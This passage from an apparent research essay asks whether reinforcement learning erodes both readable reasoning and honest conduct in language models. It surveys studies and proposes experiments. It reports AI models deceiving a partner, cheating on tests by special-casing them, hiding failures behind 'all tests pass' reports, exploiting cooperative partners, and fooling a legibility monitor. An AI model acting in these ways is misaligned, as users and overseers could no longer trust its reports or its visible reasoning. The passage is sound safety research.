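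Piche and colleagues also tried to teach reciprocity, with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to its advantage alone (how far the result beats expectations). The new method reinforces each move according to

own advantage now + c × (partner's advantage now) × (sum of own recent advantages)

where c is a positive number and recent rounds count for more. If the agent has been doing well, training favours moves that also help the partner. If it has been doing badly, training favours moves that hurt the partner. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other. Against greedy agents they averaged 26.2 to the greedy agents' 30.0, so they lost only a little. Agents trained on the two players' combined payoff got 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which took 50.6.

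The most informative test trained a new agent only on its own payoff, with a fixed reciprocating agent as its partner. The new agent learned to cooperate. It had the same kind of selfish reward as the agent that learned to deceive GPT-OSS, but its partner punished greedy play, so cooperating earned a higher payoff.

The result warrants some caution because all the successful reciprocators were Qwen2.5 models, and two of the eight runs still ended in greed. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to an Olmo 3 model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

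It is also unclear how much a partner's memory helps without training of this kind. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of released models at three stages: after pretraining, after SFT, and after preference or reward training. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds. When the players could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after the final stage. Imitation training (SFT) therefore accounts for most of the change between the first and last stages.

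Not all of this is moral decline. In a game where a player pays to benefit two others, the pretrained models gave about 54% of the time, which is close to chance, however large the benefit was. The SFT models gave about 14% of the time, but this may be because they had begun to understand the game. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a similar explanation for an unusually generous model in its tests. It also finds that repeated play combined with competition between groups sustained cooperation in two other models without further training.

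### When partners stop speaking ordinary English

Two partners who must communicate need some shared language, so language provides an older test of whether usefulness preserves a convention. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two similar pictures so that a listener could pick it out. The speaker had first learned to write captions by imitating people. At that stage, human listeners who read its captions picked the right picture 78% of the time.

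Lazaridou and colleagues then rewarded the speaker when a listener learning alongside it succeeded. The messages became more useful to that listener, whose success rate reached 82%, but less useful to human listeners, whose success rate fell to 62%, or 69% if the training included a KL penalty.

The problem also arose in an experiment without bad grammar, where the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written, so every message was fluent and true. As Lazaridou and colleagues allowed more parts of the two networks to learn together, the trained listener's success rose from 88% to 96% while human success fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The trained listener still picked correctly, because the two networks had come to use the sentence to signal some other difference that no human reader could know about.

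A fixed listener reduced this problem. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions and then froze it, so that the speaker had to adapt to ordinary usage. With the KL penalty, human success rose from 69% to 75%. But speakers also learned the fixed listener's quirks, so their scores with it no longer matched their scores with people once they had trained against it. One speaker that had trained with a changing partner scored 81% with both the fixed listener and people. A version trained against the fixed listener scored 93% with that listener and 86% with people. Another speaker scored 71% with both before training against the fixed listener, and afterward scored 80% with the listener and 68% with people.

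Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, tried to keep the meanings of words from changing by varying the task. They began with a game simple enough to solve exactly. An instructor sees a shape and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor presses a button. The reward depends on the shape and the button pressed, not on the words. Let I be the chance that the instructor names the right button, and E the chance that the executor presses the button named. Training changes I in proportion to E − ½, and E in proportion to I − ½. If I + E starts below 1, the meanings of "red" and "blue" end up swapped. For example, if the executor initially obeys the words 60% of the time but the instructor names the right button only 30% of the time, the executor will learn to do the opposite of what it is told.

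Jacob and colleagues then added a second instructor, whose version of the game rewards the opposite buttons, and both instructors shared one executor. If the instructors start alike, their first effects on the executor cancel out. Since the executor leans towards the ordinary meanings, each instructor learns to use the words that way, and both then reinforce those meanings. Jacob and colleagues prove that the meanings never swap in this game if E starts above one half.

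Training on several versions of a complex strategy game reduced the shift in what commands meant but did not eliminate it. An instructor chose from 500 commands that people had written, and an executor controlled an army. When the pair trained only to win, the executor increasingly built units other than the ones named. Jacob and colleagues summed the rates of these mismatches across unit types and got 2.98 after training on one version of the game and 1.98 after training on three. Some words shifted more than others. Jacob and colleagues suggest that misreading "swordman" as "spearman" helped the executor win more often because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game.

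Cheating on a test resembles that misreading because departing from the convention earns more reward. Varied training tasks may protect moral conventions even less well than they protect meanings. Every version of the button game reinforces the stable meanings of words because it needs them, but a task in which cheating earns nothing does not necessarily reward honesty. Shen's agent learned to break the rules even when most of its training tasks did not reward doing so.

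### Who could be the fixed listener for morals?

A moral counterpart to the fixed listener would be a judge that stays the same while the model trains and evaluates conduct as people outside the training run would. The obvious candidate is a frozen grader working from a written constitution. But keeping the text fixed does not guarantee that successive models will interpret it the same way. Claude ranks responses that Anthropic can use to train later versions of Claude. If those versions came to read "be honest about failures" as covering only failures that the user asks about, the rankings and the behaviour could shift together without any score falling. That would be a moral version of "Mike has a hat". Nobody has shown that this happens, and people at Anthropic can compare the rankings with their own judgement.

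Freezing the grader's weights would stop the grader and the model from shifting together, but the picture game suggests that the model would then learn the grader's blind spots. Lazaridou and colleagues could measure that damage only because they also tested the messages on people whose answers never fed into the reward. Developers would need a similar check on conduct, with judges whose verdicts they keep out of training.

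Ordinary users can't do this job well. Someone who asks an agent to repair software often can't tell a real fix from code written only to pass the tests, and seldom has a way to lower the reward in the training run that produced the agent.

### Where a useful convention stops

The reciprocating agents in Trust-and-Split show the limits of a convention that lasts because it benefits those who follow it. They shared with partners who could punish them, but took more for themselves when partners were trained to cooperate unconditionally, averaging 44.9 points to the partner's 37.1. In a related game about dividing hats, books and balls, the gap with such partners was wider, at 134 to 102.7. A user who accepts a coding agent's report without running the tests is in a similar position to these partners, and a convention's usefulness offers that user little protection.

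One reply is that human norms work similarly. People keep promises partly because others will think less of them, or stop dealing with them, if they don't. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people's cooperation depends on the payoffs and on what others contribute. In these experiments, contributions to a common pool decline because people don't fully match what others give. If human decency also depends partly on sanctions, it seems unfair to dismiss a model's good conduct because it was once rewarded.

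The reply is right that conduct can be dependable without being unconditional. But sanctions work on people because their reputations follow them between dealings. A coding agent that starts each job with no record of the last one has no reputation to protect unless someone builds a system that keeps one. Otherwise, sanctions have to come during training, and only for breaches that a grader or partner can detect.

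Training has one advantage over human sanctions because the model's weights stop changing when it ends. A habit that was rewarded during training can persist in deployment, where it no longer is, provided the model has not learned to tell training from deployment. Shen's penalised agent, for example, mostly kept to the rules on unfamiliar tasks. The reciprocating agents, by contrast, had learned to treat partners differently because doing so brought them more reward. If a coding agent trains with some users who check its reports and others who don't, its honesty towards the first group should carry over to the second unless it can tell them apart before it reports. In that case, it can learn to be honest only with the users who check.

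## How strongly pretraining holds either habit in place

A grader or a watchful partner protects a habit by rewarding it. A habit might also last without any reward, if reinforcement learning changes a model too little to undo what it learned from trillions of words of human text.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes thinks language models owe most of their ability to imitation, partly because pretraining supplies far more information than RLVR. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail grade in RLVR carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. He estimates that even if RLVR took up half of a model's training compute, it might contribute only 0.01% of the information.

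Byrnes also cites experiments that give a base model many tries at a problem. On his account, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that when a model trained with RLVR could solve a problem, its base model generally could too, though perhaps only once in the first thousand attempts. He uses made-up probabilities to compare how much imitation and RLVR contribute. Suppose random text has a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of solving a task, imitation raises the chance to one in a thousand, and RLVR raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit of selection, imitation supplied 322 bits and RLVR about 10. Byrnes thinks that proportion is about right.

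Researchers at Nvidia claim that long reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model would miss in any number of attempts. Byrnes is unconvinced, because an ability can look new when training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, a base model that gets each step right 10% of the time will succeed once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. If RLVR raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time.

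Byrnes warns that the many-tries experiments are old for this field and used open models. They may understate what RLVR contributes to the strongest models of 2026.

### Shah's forecast for readable reasoning

Byrnes argues that because reasoning is still readable, RLVR cannot have changed models very much. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, reasons in the opposite direction, from the weakness of reinforcement learning to readable reasoning. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that models are "born speaking English" and that reinforcement learning is very inefficient compared with pretraining, so building a whole new language for reasoning is far beyond what it does at present. He therefore expects reasoning to stay readable for some time. In December 2025 his median guess was another four or five years, though he adds that no theorem guarantees this.

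Shah supports the forecast by citing attempts to let models reason without words. In Coconut, one such method, the model feeds a list of numbers from inside the network back into itself instead of a token. Shah reads the follow-up papers as showing that this worked less well than restricting the model to a weighted mixture of ordinary tokens. A private code might be better for reasoning in principle, but a model that adopts one loses much of what it learned from human text.

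Each argument takes the other's conclusion as its premise, so both need independent evidence, such as the many-tries experiments. Both men also cite an interpretability study that concluded that RLVR mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform.

The forecast also depends on how developers build models. Pretraining is efficient for its size because processors can work on many tokens in parallel, and this favours designs that must write out any long sequence of steps. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that this incentive depends on what each training stage costs, regardless of what it contributes. If reinforcement learning comes to take up most of the training budget, developers will have less reason to keep such designs. Byrnes accepted the point and added a caveat about future changes in training.

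Shah's argument applies better to a wholly new language than to smaller changes. OpenAI's o3 kept using English words, but "watchers" took on a new meaning, and a small amount of training could easily produce a change like that.

### How little it takes to change conduct

Another commenter objected that bits are a poor measure of what matters, because most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. Its goals and dispositions might take very little information to specify, so a training stage that supplies few bits could still rewrite them. Byrnes replied that goals come from pretraining too. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, such continuations become actions.

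Byrnes's own measure supports the objection. If the coding agent goes from hiding 5% of its failures to hiding 95%, concealment becomes 19 times as likely, an increase of about 4 bits. In his example, RLVR supplied 10 bits to make a single skill reliable. Reversing a moral convention therefore takes less than half as much selection as mastering one hard task, provided the reward favours the reversal. The collapse of honesty in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic model shows that such a reversal can happen quickly.

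Byrnes also suggested that RLVR might account for only 0.01% of the change to a model's weights. A third commenter doubted this because training on a successful attempt adjusts the weights for every token in it, much as pretraining would. Even if the figure were accurate, we could infer little from it about a model's conduct, because the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to what the model loses.

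### Amplifying one pattern among several

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own small models to study how reinforcement learning affects habits from pretraining. The models had 150 million or 1 billion weights and were trained on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM's solutions were short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1's were code in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2's were ordinary prose. They then rewarded correct answers to school mathematics problems and tracked which format the models used.

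In nearly every run, the model settled on one format, usually within its first pass over the problems. This was not always the format it had used most at first. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up writing almost entirely in TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of passes over OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started from a similar mixture but moved to OpenMathInstruct1 instead. That format had been less accurate than TinyGSM's at the start, and the model's final accuracy was lower.

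The format a model settled on also depended on its size. After pretraining on all three collections, the small model came to answer with TinyGSM-style programs. The larger model came to answer in prose, although prose was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM's was its most accurate. In the small model, a stronger KL penalty preserved some prose answers with little change in accuracy.

Training also made some habits more uniform even though they could hardly have affected the answer. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the notes in its programs, but gradually settled on one kind. A similar process could produce a dialect if training amplified small preferences across many choices between almost equally likely options.

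These results support Byrnes and Shah in one respect, because the models used formats they already had and did not invent new ones. The results are less reassuring about conduct, because pretraining text contains excuses and cover-ups as well as honest bug reports. If reinforcement learning can raise a format's frequency from 28% to nearly 100%, a base model that usually behaves well will not necessarily keep doing so. Training could favour the excuses and cover-ups without taking the model outside the range of human conduct.

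### Staying close to the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. When reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on these benchmarks barely changed. SFT models with similar scores on the new task lost much more of their old ability.

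To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train many times. It had learned to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, and its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so there were many equally good solutions. The divergence between the new and old models' outputs on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, the same measure accounted for 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small network, and large movements sometimes caused no forgetting.

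Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model because the model learns from its own attempts. In their chemistry task, a method that reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored its mistakes caused as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that learned from good and bad answers the model hadn't written caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the base model's caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The forgetting thus depends on how far the examples move the model from its base, and imitation need not cause it.

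This fits the evidence on refusals, which survived reinforcement learning better than they survived SFT on worked solutions. But the benchmarks measure abilities, and the closest to a measure of conduct is one that tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they do not know whether the pattern holds in frontier models.

A model can also stay close to its base model without staying honest. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward leads to the policy nearest to the base model among those that always succeed. That policy drops the base model's failed attempts and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. Its distance from the base model is ln(1 / s), where s is the share of the base model's attempts that succeed.

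Suppose the base coding agent passes all twelve tests by a real repair in 19 attempts out of 100 and by special-casing in one. The nearest policy that always passes makes a real repair 95% of the time and cheats 5% of the time, at a distance of 1.6 from the base model. On a harder task, a real repair might succeed once in 1,000 attempts while special-casing still works once in 100. The nearest policy then cheats 91% of the time, at a distance of 4.5. The base model cheats equally often on both tasks, but cheating makes up a larger share of its successes on the harder one. Harder tasks also require a larger move away from the base model, which is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that language drifts most on tasks new to the model.

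Real training does not always find the nearest policy. The theorem assumes that a network that can represent two policies can also represent any mixture of them, but shared weights do not guarantee this. The model in *Echo Chamber* that gave up its more accurate format also moved further than necessary, since the nearest policy would have kept both formats in proportion to the correct answers each produced.

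### When pretraining pulls the reasoning into English

A model can even drift towards a strong habit from pretraining. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports experiments with three small models and school mathematics problems translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. The reward depended only on the answer. The researchers measured the share of words in each response, excluding the mathematics, that were in the language of the question. They call the switch to the main pretraining language cross-lingual collapse.

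| Model | Language of the questions | Accuracy, before and after | Words in that language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1 billion weights) | Korean | 6.6%, 46.5% | 93.7%, 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Ukrainian | 53.8%, 70.9% | 82.9%, 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Thai | 58.3%, 74.6% | 94.2%, 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Thai | 36.6%, 68.3% | 87.2%, 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Ukrainian | 34.8%, 39.7% | 98.8%, 99.3% |

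OLMo 2, which was trained almost entirely on English, switched to English in all five languages. Llama switched only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai. Accuracy rose by 17 to 45 points in the seven model-language pairs where the model switched, and by 1 to 16 points in the other eight. OLMo 2 had more room to improve, but the gap suggests that switching itself helped raise accuracy.

The researchers attribute the change to sampling. A model occasionally answers a Korean question in English by chance, and because it reasons better in English, these answers are correct more often and training reinforces them. The advantage of English grows on harder problems. After 2,000 steps on school problems, Qwen kept 94% of its words in Korean, but only 14.5% when the training set also included harder problems. Its accuracy on a harder test was 46.7% after training on the mixed set and 27.1% after training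 on school problems alone. After SFT on Korean solutions to the mixed set, 94.5% of its words on that test were in Korean and its accuracy was 30.9%.

Holding a model to the language of the question lowered its accuracy. With a reward for Ukrainian words, Llama wrote 82% of its words in Ukrainian, but its accuracy was 62.5% instead of 70.9%. Discarding attempts that were mostly in English gave 88% Ukrainian and 63.8% accuracy. Less random sampling and training on four languages at once also kept most of the Ukrainian, but lowered accuracy by between 5 and 8 points. This is much clearer evidence of contrary pressure than DeepSeek's small loss from its language reward, although it concerns only the choice of language. Switching to English isn't limited to the smallest models, since a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 did it too. However, an 8-billion-weight Llama mostly kept to Chinese and Korean.

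The models switched from reasoning in Ukrainian to reasoning in English because pretraining had taught them English better. A Ukrainian pupil could no longer follow the explanation, though an English-speaking monitor now could.

### The commonest moral pattern in human text

If reward can pull a model's language towards what is most common in pretraining, it might do the same to the model's conduct. That raises the question of which moral pattern is most common in human text.

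In the language experiments, the models moved towards what was most common in their training text overall, even though people usually answer a Ukrainian question in Ukrainian. In the coding agent's case, people may usually admit that a test failed, but the most common closing message in software projects is probably some version of "done, all tests pass", because people tend to submit work once it passes. Someone hiding a failure writes the same message, and nothing in the text marks it as a lie. A model that moved from the usual response to a failed test towards the most common message overall would report success whether or not the tests had passed.

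This is a conjecture, and the comparison holds only if the reward favors dishonest reports as it favored English, which won because it produced more correct answers. A grader that only runs the tests would not favor a false report of success, but one that gives higher scores to good news would. Frequency alone did not decide the outcome in any of these experiments either. The prose format that won in the larger *Echo Chamber* model was the rarest in its training text, so counting honest and dishonest passages would not be enough to predict which pattern a model settles on.

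### Characters learned from text

Pretraining may also tie a model's conduct to whole characters. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes the persona selection model in its essay *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns from human text to write as many kinds of writer would. Training it to give a particular response would then make it more like the kind of writer who responds that way, including in matters the training never touched.

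This could protect moral conventions. If a reward for careful testing makes the coding agent more like a conscientious programmer, it may also admit failures more readily, because conscientious programmers do. The same mechanism can do harm when training rewards cheating, as the experiments with inoculation prompting suggested. It would also explain how a small amount of training can have a broad effect. Pretraining has already supplied the details of each character, so selecting one from sixteen takes only four bits.

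The characters a model can learn from pretraining include bad ones. A commenter on Byrnes's post notes that pretraining text contains the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens, so the idea that a model will stay close to this text does little to reassure them. Byrnes gives the example of Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he believes had no reinforcement learning. It behaved very badly, but in a way he calls human. Forethought also describes experiments in which models learned from writing about misaligned AI that AIs behave badly, and then behaved badly themselves. Later training removed most of this effect.

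The hypothesis does not fit all the evidence. A change of character should have affected more than cheating, but Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated with almost no wider misconduct. The hypothesis also does not explain o3's repeated nonsense, which does not resemble human writing.

### What new models inherit from old ones

Forethought describes a common practice in which a company runs a model on problems with checkable answers, then adds the successful reasoning or answers to the next model's training data. Byrnes would count such data as a product of reinforcement learning, even though the next model learns from it by imitation. An ability that a model learns by imitation may therefore not come from people.

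Models can pass on habits in this way even when the developer tries to remove them. In experiments that Forethought cites, a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers deleted every example of the teacher acting on them. In others, a student picked up its teacher's preference for something even though the model filtering the training data had been told what to look for. Forethought expects that developers can correct specific, visible habits by adding contrary examples, but general attitudes could be much harder to change.

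Training a new model on an earlier model's attempts probably preserves readable reasoning better than it preserves the admission of failure. The new model learns to reason in plain English from successful attempts written that way, just as it would learn o3's vocabulary from attempts that used it. But if a company keeps only the attempts that pass, it discards every attempt in which the coding agent failed and said so. An attempt that passed by special-casing a test stays in unless someone detects the cheat. The new model would then see many reports of success, some of them misleading, and no honest reports of failure unless developers deliberately added them.

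### Is conduct held more firmly than grammar?

Nearly all human text follows the grammar of some language, and each sentence trains the model further in it. The moral conduct described in that text is much less uniform. Novels, court reports and history books are full of lies and betrayals, and the model has to predict those passages too, including what a liar would say next.

A story can depict a breach of convention without recommending it. Stories often show the harm a lie does, and a model can learn from them that people condemn lying. That knowledge seems durable, judging by Yong and Bach's tests with harmful requests. Pretraining does less to make a model act on it, because human text contains plenty of people who know a convention and break it anyway.

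The training experiments also suggest that pretraining holds ordinary prose in place more strongly than honesty when reward opposes them. Models often kept writing ordinary prose when the SPAR team rewarded them for abandoning it, whereas honesty collapsed in Bottman and Oblomkov's models once bluffing brought more reward. The two experiments used different models and rewards, so they don't measure how much stronger the hold on prose is.

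The comparison is less clear when the reward depends on neither habit. If training amplifies whichever option is more likely at the start, a well-established moral convention could outlast reasoning in ordinary prose, at least until a task rewards dishonesty.

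## Experiments that could show a shared cause

Researchers have mostly measured readable reasoning and moral conduct in different models, trained on different rewards. If the two share a cause, its effects on both should appear in the same training runs. No published study appears to have tracked both closely across many runs, though some have nearly done so.

### The nearest existing studies

The UK AI Security Institute's work on reward hacking in open models comes closest to testing for a shared cause. Golechha and colleagues recorded how often each model cheated during training and tested the models for wider misconduct. For some runs, they also checked the reasoning for gibberish and for mismatches between what the model wrote and what it did.

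These measurements were not taken at the same points in training. The team published misconduct scores for every saved version of only one run. For the others, they picked by hand a version from just after cheating peaked. The smaller Olmo model reasoned much less faithfully with a KL penalty, yet its average score for wider misconduct was 4.3% with the penalty and 4.0% without it, though this comparison of a single pair of runs can't establish much.

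OpenAI tracked both word meanings and misconduct during o3's capability training, but that was also a single run, so we can't tell whether a run with less drift in word meanings would have ended with less misconduct.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) offers a better design. It trained pairs of models with the same starting weights and prompts but different rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, and one model was rewarded for respecting it and the other for exceeding it. A second task rewarded a biased judge, and a third rewarded code that passed some tests but failed others. Across the three tasks and three starting models, the models with the faulty reward violated the prompt's intent 87% of the time, compared with 5% for their partners.

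A second model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. In the word-limit task, models often reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. This study measured whether the reasoning revealed the violation, not whether a person could follow the prose, and it did not test conduct outside the trained tasks.

The five experiments described next are proposals.

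### Proposal 1: compare runs instead of checkpoints

A team would train 20 copies of one model on the same tasks with the same outcome reward, changing only the random seed. At every checkpoint, it would measure how readable the reasoning is and how often the model follows a moral convention that does not affect the reward, such as a coding agent admitting that a test failed. It would then calculate how much each measure changed over each run and correlate the two changes across the 20 runs.

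If the habits share a cause, the runs that lose the most readability should also lose the most candour. If the change in each habit clearly varies from run to run but the two changes are unrelated, that counts against a shared cause.

A correlation across the checkpoints of a single run would be weak evidence of a shared cause, because any two measures that change steadily during training will correlate. If a readability score falls in a straight line from 90 to 70 while admissions fall in a straight line from 95% to 85%, the correlation is perfect even if the causes are unrelated. Saving more checkpoints doesn't help, since they all belong to the same run.

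In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a Qwen coding model on tests that it could cheat. At each checkpoint, they showed the model faulty solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model's score on these questions accounted for 77% of the variation between checkpoints in its misconduct on unrelated questions. They acknowledge that this could reflect a shared time trend, but note that the score began to rise about 45 steps before the misconduct did. Unrelated trends can also start at different times, so this order does not rule out a shared time trend.

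Their analysis of cheating is more convincing because it compares checkpoints with similar current behaviour. Among checkpoints where the model cheated less than 5% of the time, the cheating rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with the lowest scores and 37% for those with the highest. The same analysis could test whether readability gives early warning, by checking if it predicts later behaviour among checkpoints that currently behave the same.

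The number of runs comes from a standard approximation:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

Here r is the true correlation, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation (the test's power). The inverse hyperbolic tangent, arctanh, puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is roughly constant. For r = 0.6, the formula gives 19.3, so the team needs about 20 runs. The team would need 47 runs for r = 0.4 and 85 for r = 0.3.

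Even 20 runs give an imprecise answer. If the measured correlation is 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Noise in the scores also weakens the measured correlation. If only 70% of the variation in each score reflects real differences between runs, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.42, and the team will need 43 runs to detect it.

Testing each model on thousands of questions can't make up for having few runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misconduct after reward hacking, notes that pooling test scores from several runs can understate how much the runs differ, so it repeats its comparisons with one score per run. Its permutation test compares the observed difference with the differences produced by every possible regrouping of the runs. With four or five runs per condition, this test cannot give a p-value below 0.008. With three runs per condition, the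 minimum is 0.1, so even a perfect separation between the groups would not be significant at the 5% level.

Runs that learn more may change more in every respect, which would make the loss of readable reasoning correlate with the erosion of moral conventions even without a specific link between them. The team should therefore compare runs at equal reward. A shared cause could also affect every run equally, so the differences between seeds would be only noise. To detect such a cause, the team has to vary the possible causes deliberately.

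### Proposal 2: vary four training settings separately

The settings are the KL penalty, sampling temperature, task novelty and a length penalty. Two levels of each give 16 combinations, and running each combination twice gives 32 runs. The effect of each setting can then be estimated by comparing the 16 runs at one level with the 16 at the other. The tests should be impossible to cheat, because otherwise harder tasks would also increase the advantage of cheating.

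A weaker KL penalty, a higher temperature and less familiar tasks all give the model more room to move away from its earlier habits. If the cause is shared, each of these changes should reduce both readability and candour. A length penalty should mainly reduce readability, since it rewards the model for dropping words from its reasoning but not for dishonesty. The penalty needs to count only chain-of-thought tokens, so that it doesn't also discourage the model from reporting failures fully.

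If the first three settings affect readability but not candour, that counts against a shared cause. A fall in candour under the length penalty would be more surprising, and would suggest that compressing the language itself worsens the model's conduct, perhaps because the model comes to write like a hurried and careless person.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that widely used software libraries have incorrectly calculated the KL penalty's effect on the weights, so some training runs don't optimise the objective that the researchers intended. The team should therefore measure how far each model moved from its base model. The penalty will probably restrain a long chain of thought more than a single moral choice, so the team should compare the directions of the effects more than their sizes.

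High-temperature sampling can garble the final message as well as the reasoning, so the team should test every finished model at the same ordinary temperature. To vary task novelty, the team could use one set of problems that the base model solves in 40% of attempts and another that it solves in 2%. If the model never solved a problem, training would have no correct answers to reinforce.

### Proposal 3: plant a moral habit and an arbitrary one

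The argument's premises imply that outcome reward erodes moral conventions because it doesn't score them, which is also true of many other habits. A team could test this by giving the coding agent a moral habit and an arbitrary habit of equal starting strength, then comparing how much of each remains after training with outcome reward.

The team would first fine-tune the agent on example final messages written after a failed test. In these messages, the agent follows a moral convention by admitting the failure. It also follows an arbitrary one by writing the number of files it changed as a word ("three files") instead of a numeral, though human programmers write numbers both ways. Fine-tuning would continue until the agent follows each convention 95% of the time. The team would then train the agent on outcome reward, using a grader that runs the tests and never reads the message.

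If outcome reward erodes whatever it doesn't reinforce, admissions and number words should decline at about the same rate, and readability should decline with them. If number words disappear while admissions remain, honesty has some support that an arbitrary habit lacks. If the reverse happens, something in the training works against honesty in particular. Either result would count against the argument.

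One habit can be harder to break than another that is equally frequent. Pretraining may support the admission in many ways, while only the recent fine-tuning supports the number words. Before the reinforcement learning, the team could train spare copies of the agent on contrary examples and count how many it takes to reduce each habit's frequency to 50%.

The team could also train a mirror group of agents to *hide* their failures and to write numerals, again 95% of the time. If pretraining favours honesty, concealment should fade in the mirror group while admission lasts in the main one. If outcome training damages honesty itself, admission should fade and concealment should last.

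A reasonable plan has three groups of 20 runs. The main group and the mirror group train on sealed tests, which the agent can't cheat. The third group has the same planted habits as the main group but trains on tests that the agent can cheat. The team gives every finished agent 400 sealed tasks whose tests contradict each other, so every attempt fails and leaves the agent with a failure to report. With 400 messages per agent, the team can measure a rate near 95% to within about two percentage points. If the gap between the two habits varies across runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 runs have about 80% power to detect an average gap of 7 points.

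A program can find the number words. Another program records which tests failed, and a language model can judge whether the message reports them, with people checking a sample.

The team should convert the rates to log-odds before averaging them, because a rate near 100% has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose a model follows a habit 95% of the time, and chance alone raises the log-odds by one in half of the runs and lowers them by one in the other half. The rates become 98.1% and 87.5%, which average 92.8%, so the habit seems to have decayed even though the average log-odds did not change. A readability score that starts near its maximum can show the same false decline.

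The three routes by which a habit can change predict different results on the sealed test tasks:

| Route | After training on sealed tests | After training on cheatable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected drift | Each habit strengthens in some runs and weakens in others, with little average change in log-odds | The same |
| Contrary pressure | Neither habit changes on average | The agent learns to cheat in training but still admits failures on sealed tasks |
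| Spillover | Admissions move in the same direction in most runs, and number words may not | Admissions fall even on sealed tasks, and number words fall less or not at all |

Both habits might also fall along with readability in most of the sealed runs. This result would best support the argument in premises. It would probably mean that reinforcement learning was overwriting recent fine-tuning in general, a broad form of spillover. The mirror group could confirm this, because planted concealment and numerals should then fade too.

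### Proposal 4: restore the language and watch the conduct

If one process erodes both readable reasoning and moral conventions, making the reasoning readable again may also improve the model's conduct. To test this, a team could take a checkpoint at which both have declined and continue training it in three branches, all with the original outcome reward. The first branch adds a reward for ordinary language in the reasoning, the second adds an equally large reward for something irrelevant, such as numbering the steps, and the third adds nothing. Beigi and colleagues studied cheating in the same way, by copying one checkpoint and training the copies under several different rewards.

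If readability and candour decline for the same reason, candour should recover most in the branch with the language reward, even though nothing in that branch rewards candour. If the prose becomes readable again but the agent keeps hiding its failures, that counts against a shared cause.

A recovery would not necessarily show a shared cause, because a judge that prefers clear and well-mannered reasoning might improve the manners of the final message, whatever had damaged them. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can change the reasoning, and training on the reasoning could likewise change the outputs. The reward should therefore measure only the language, for example by counting words in the expected language. The team should also apply it to models whose reasoning never became unreadable. If their candour improves just as much, the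 reward is improving conduct directly rather than by restoring readable reasoning.

The model may also learn to fool the measure of language. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a researcher rewarded a small model for reaching correct answers through reasoning that did not look like readable mathematics. The model sometimes learned to deceive the AI monitor that judged legibility. After the researcher strengthened the monitor, about 4,000 training steps did not produce reasoning that was both illegible and useful. A model could exploit a reward *for* readability in a similar way, so the team needs a second measure, kept out of training, to confirm that readability has returned.

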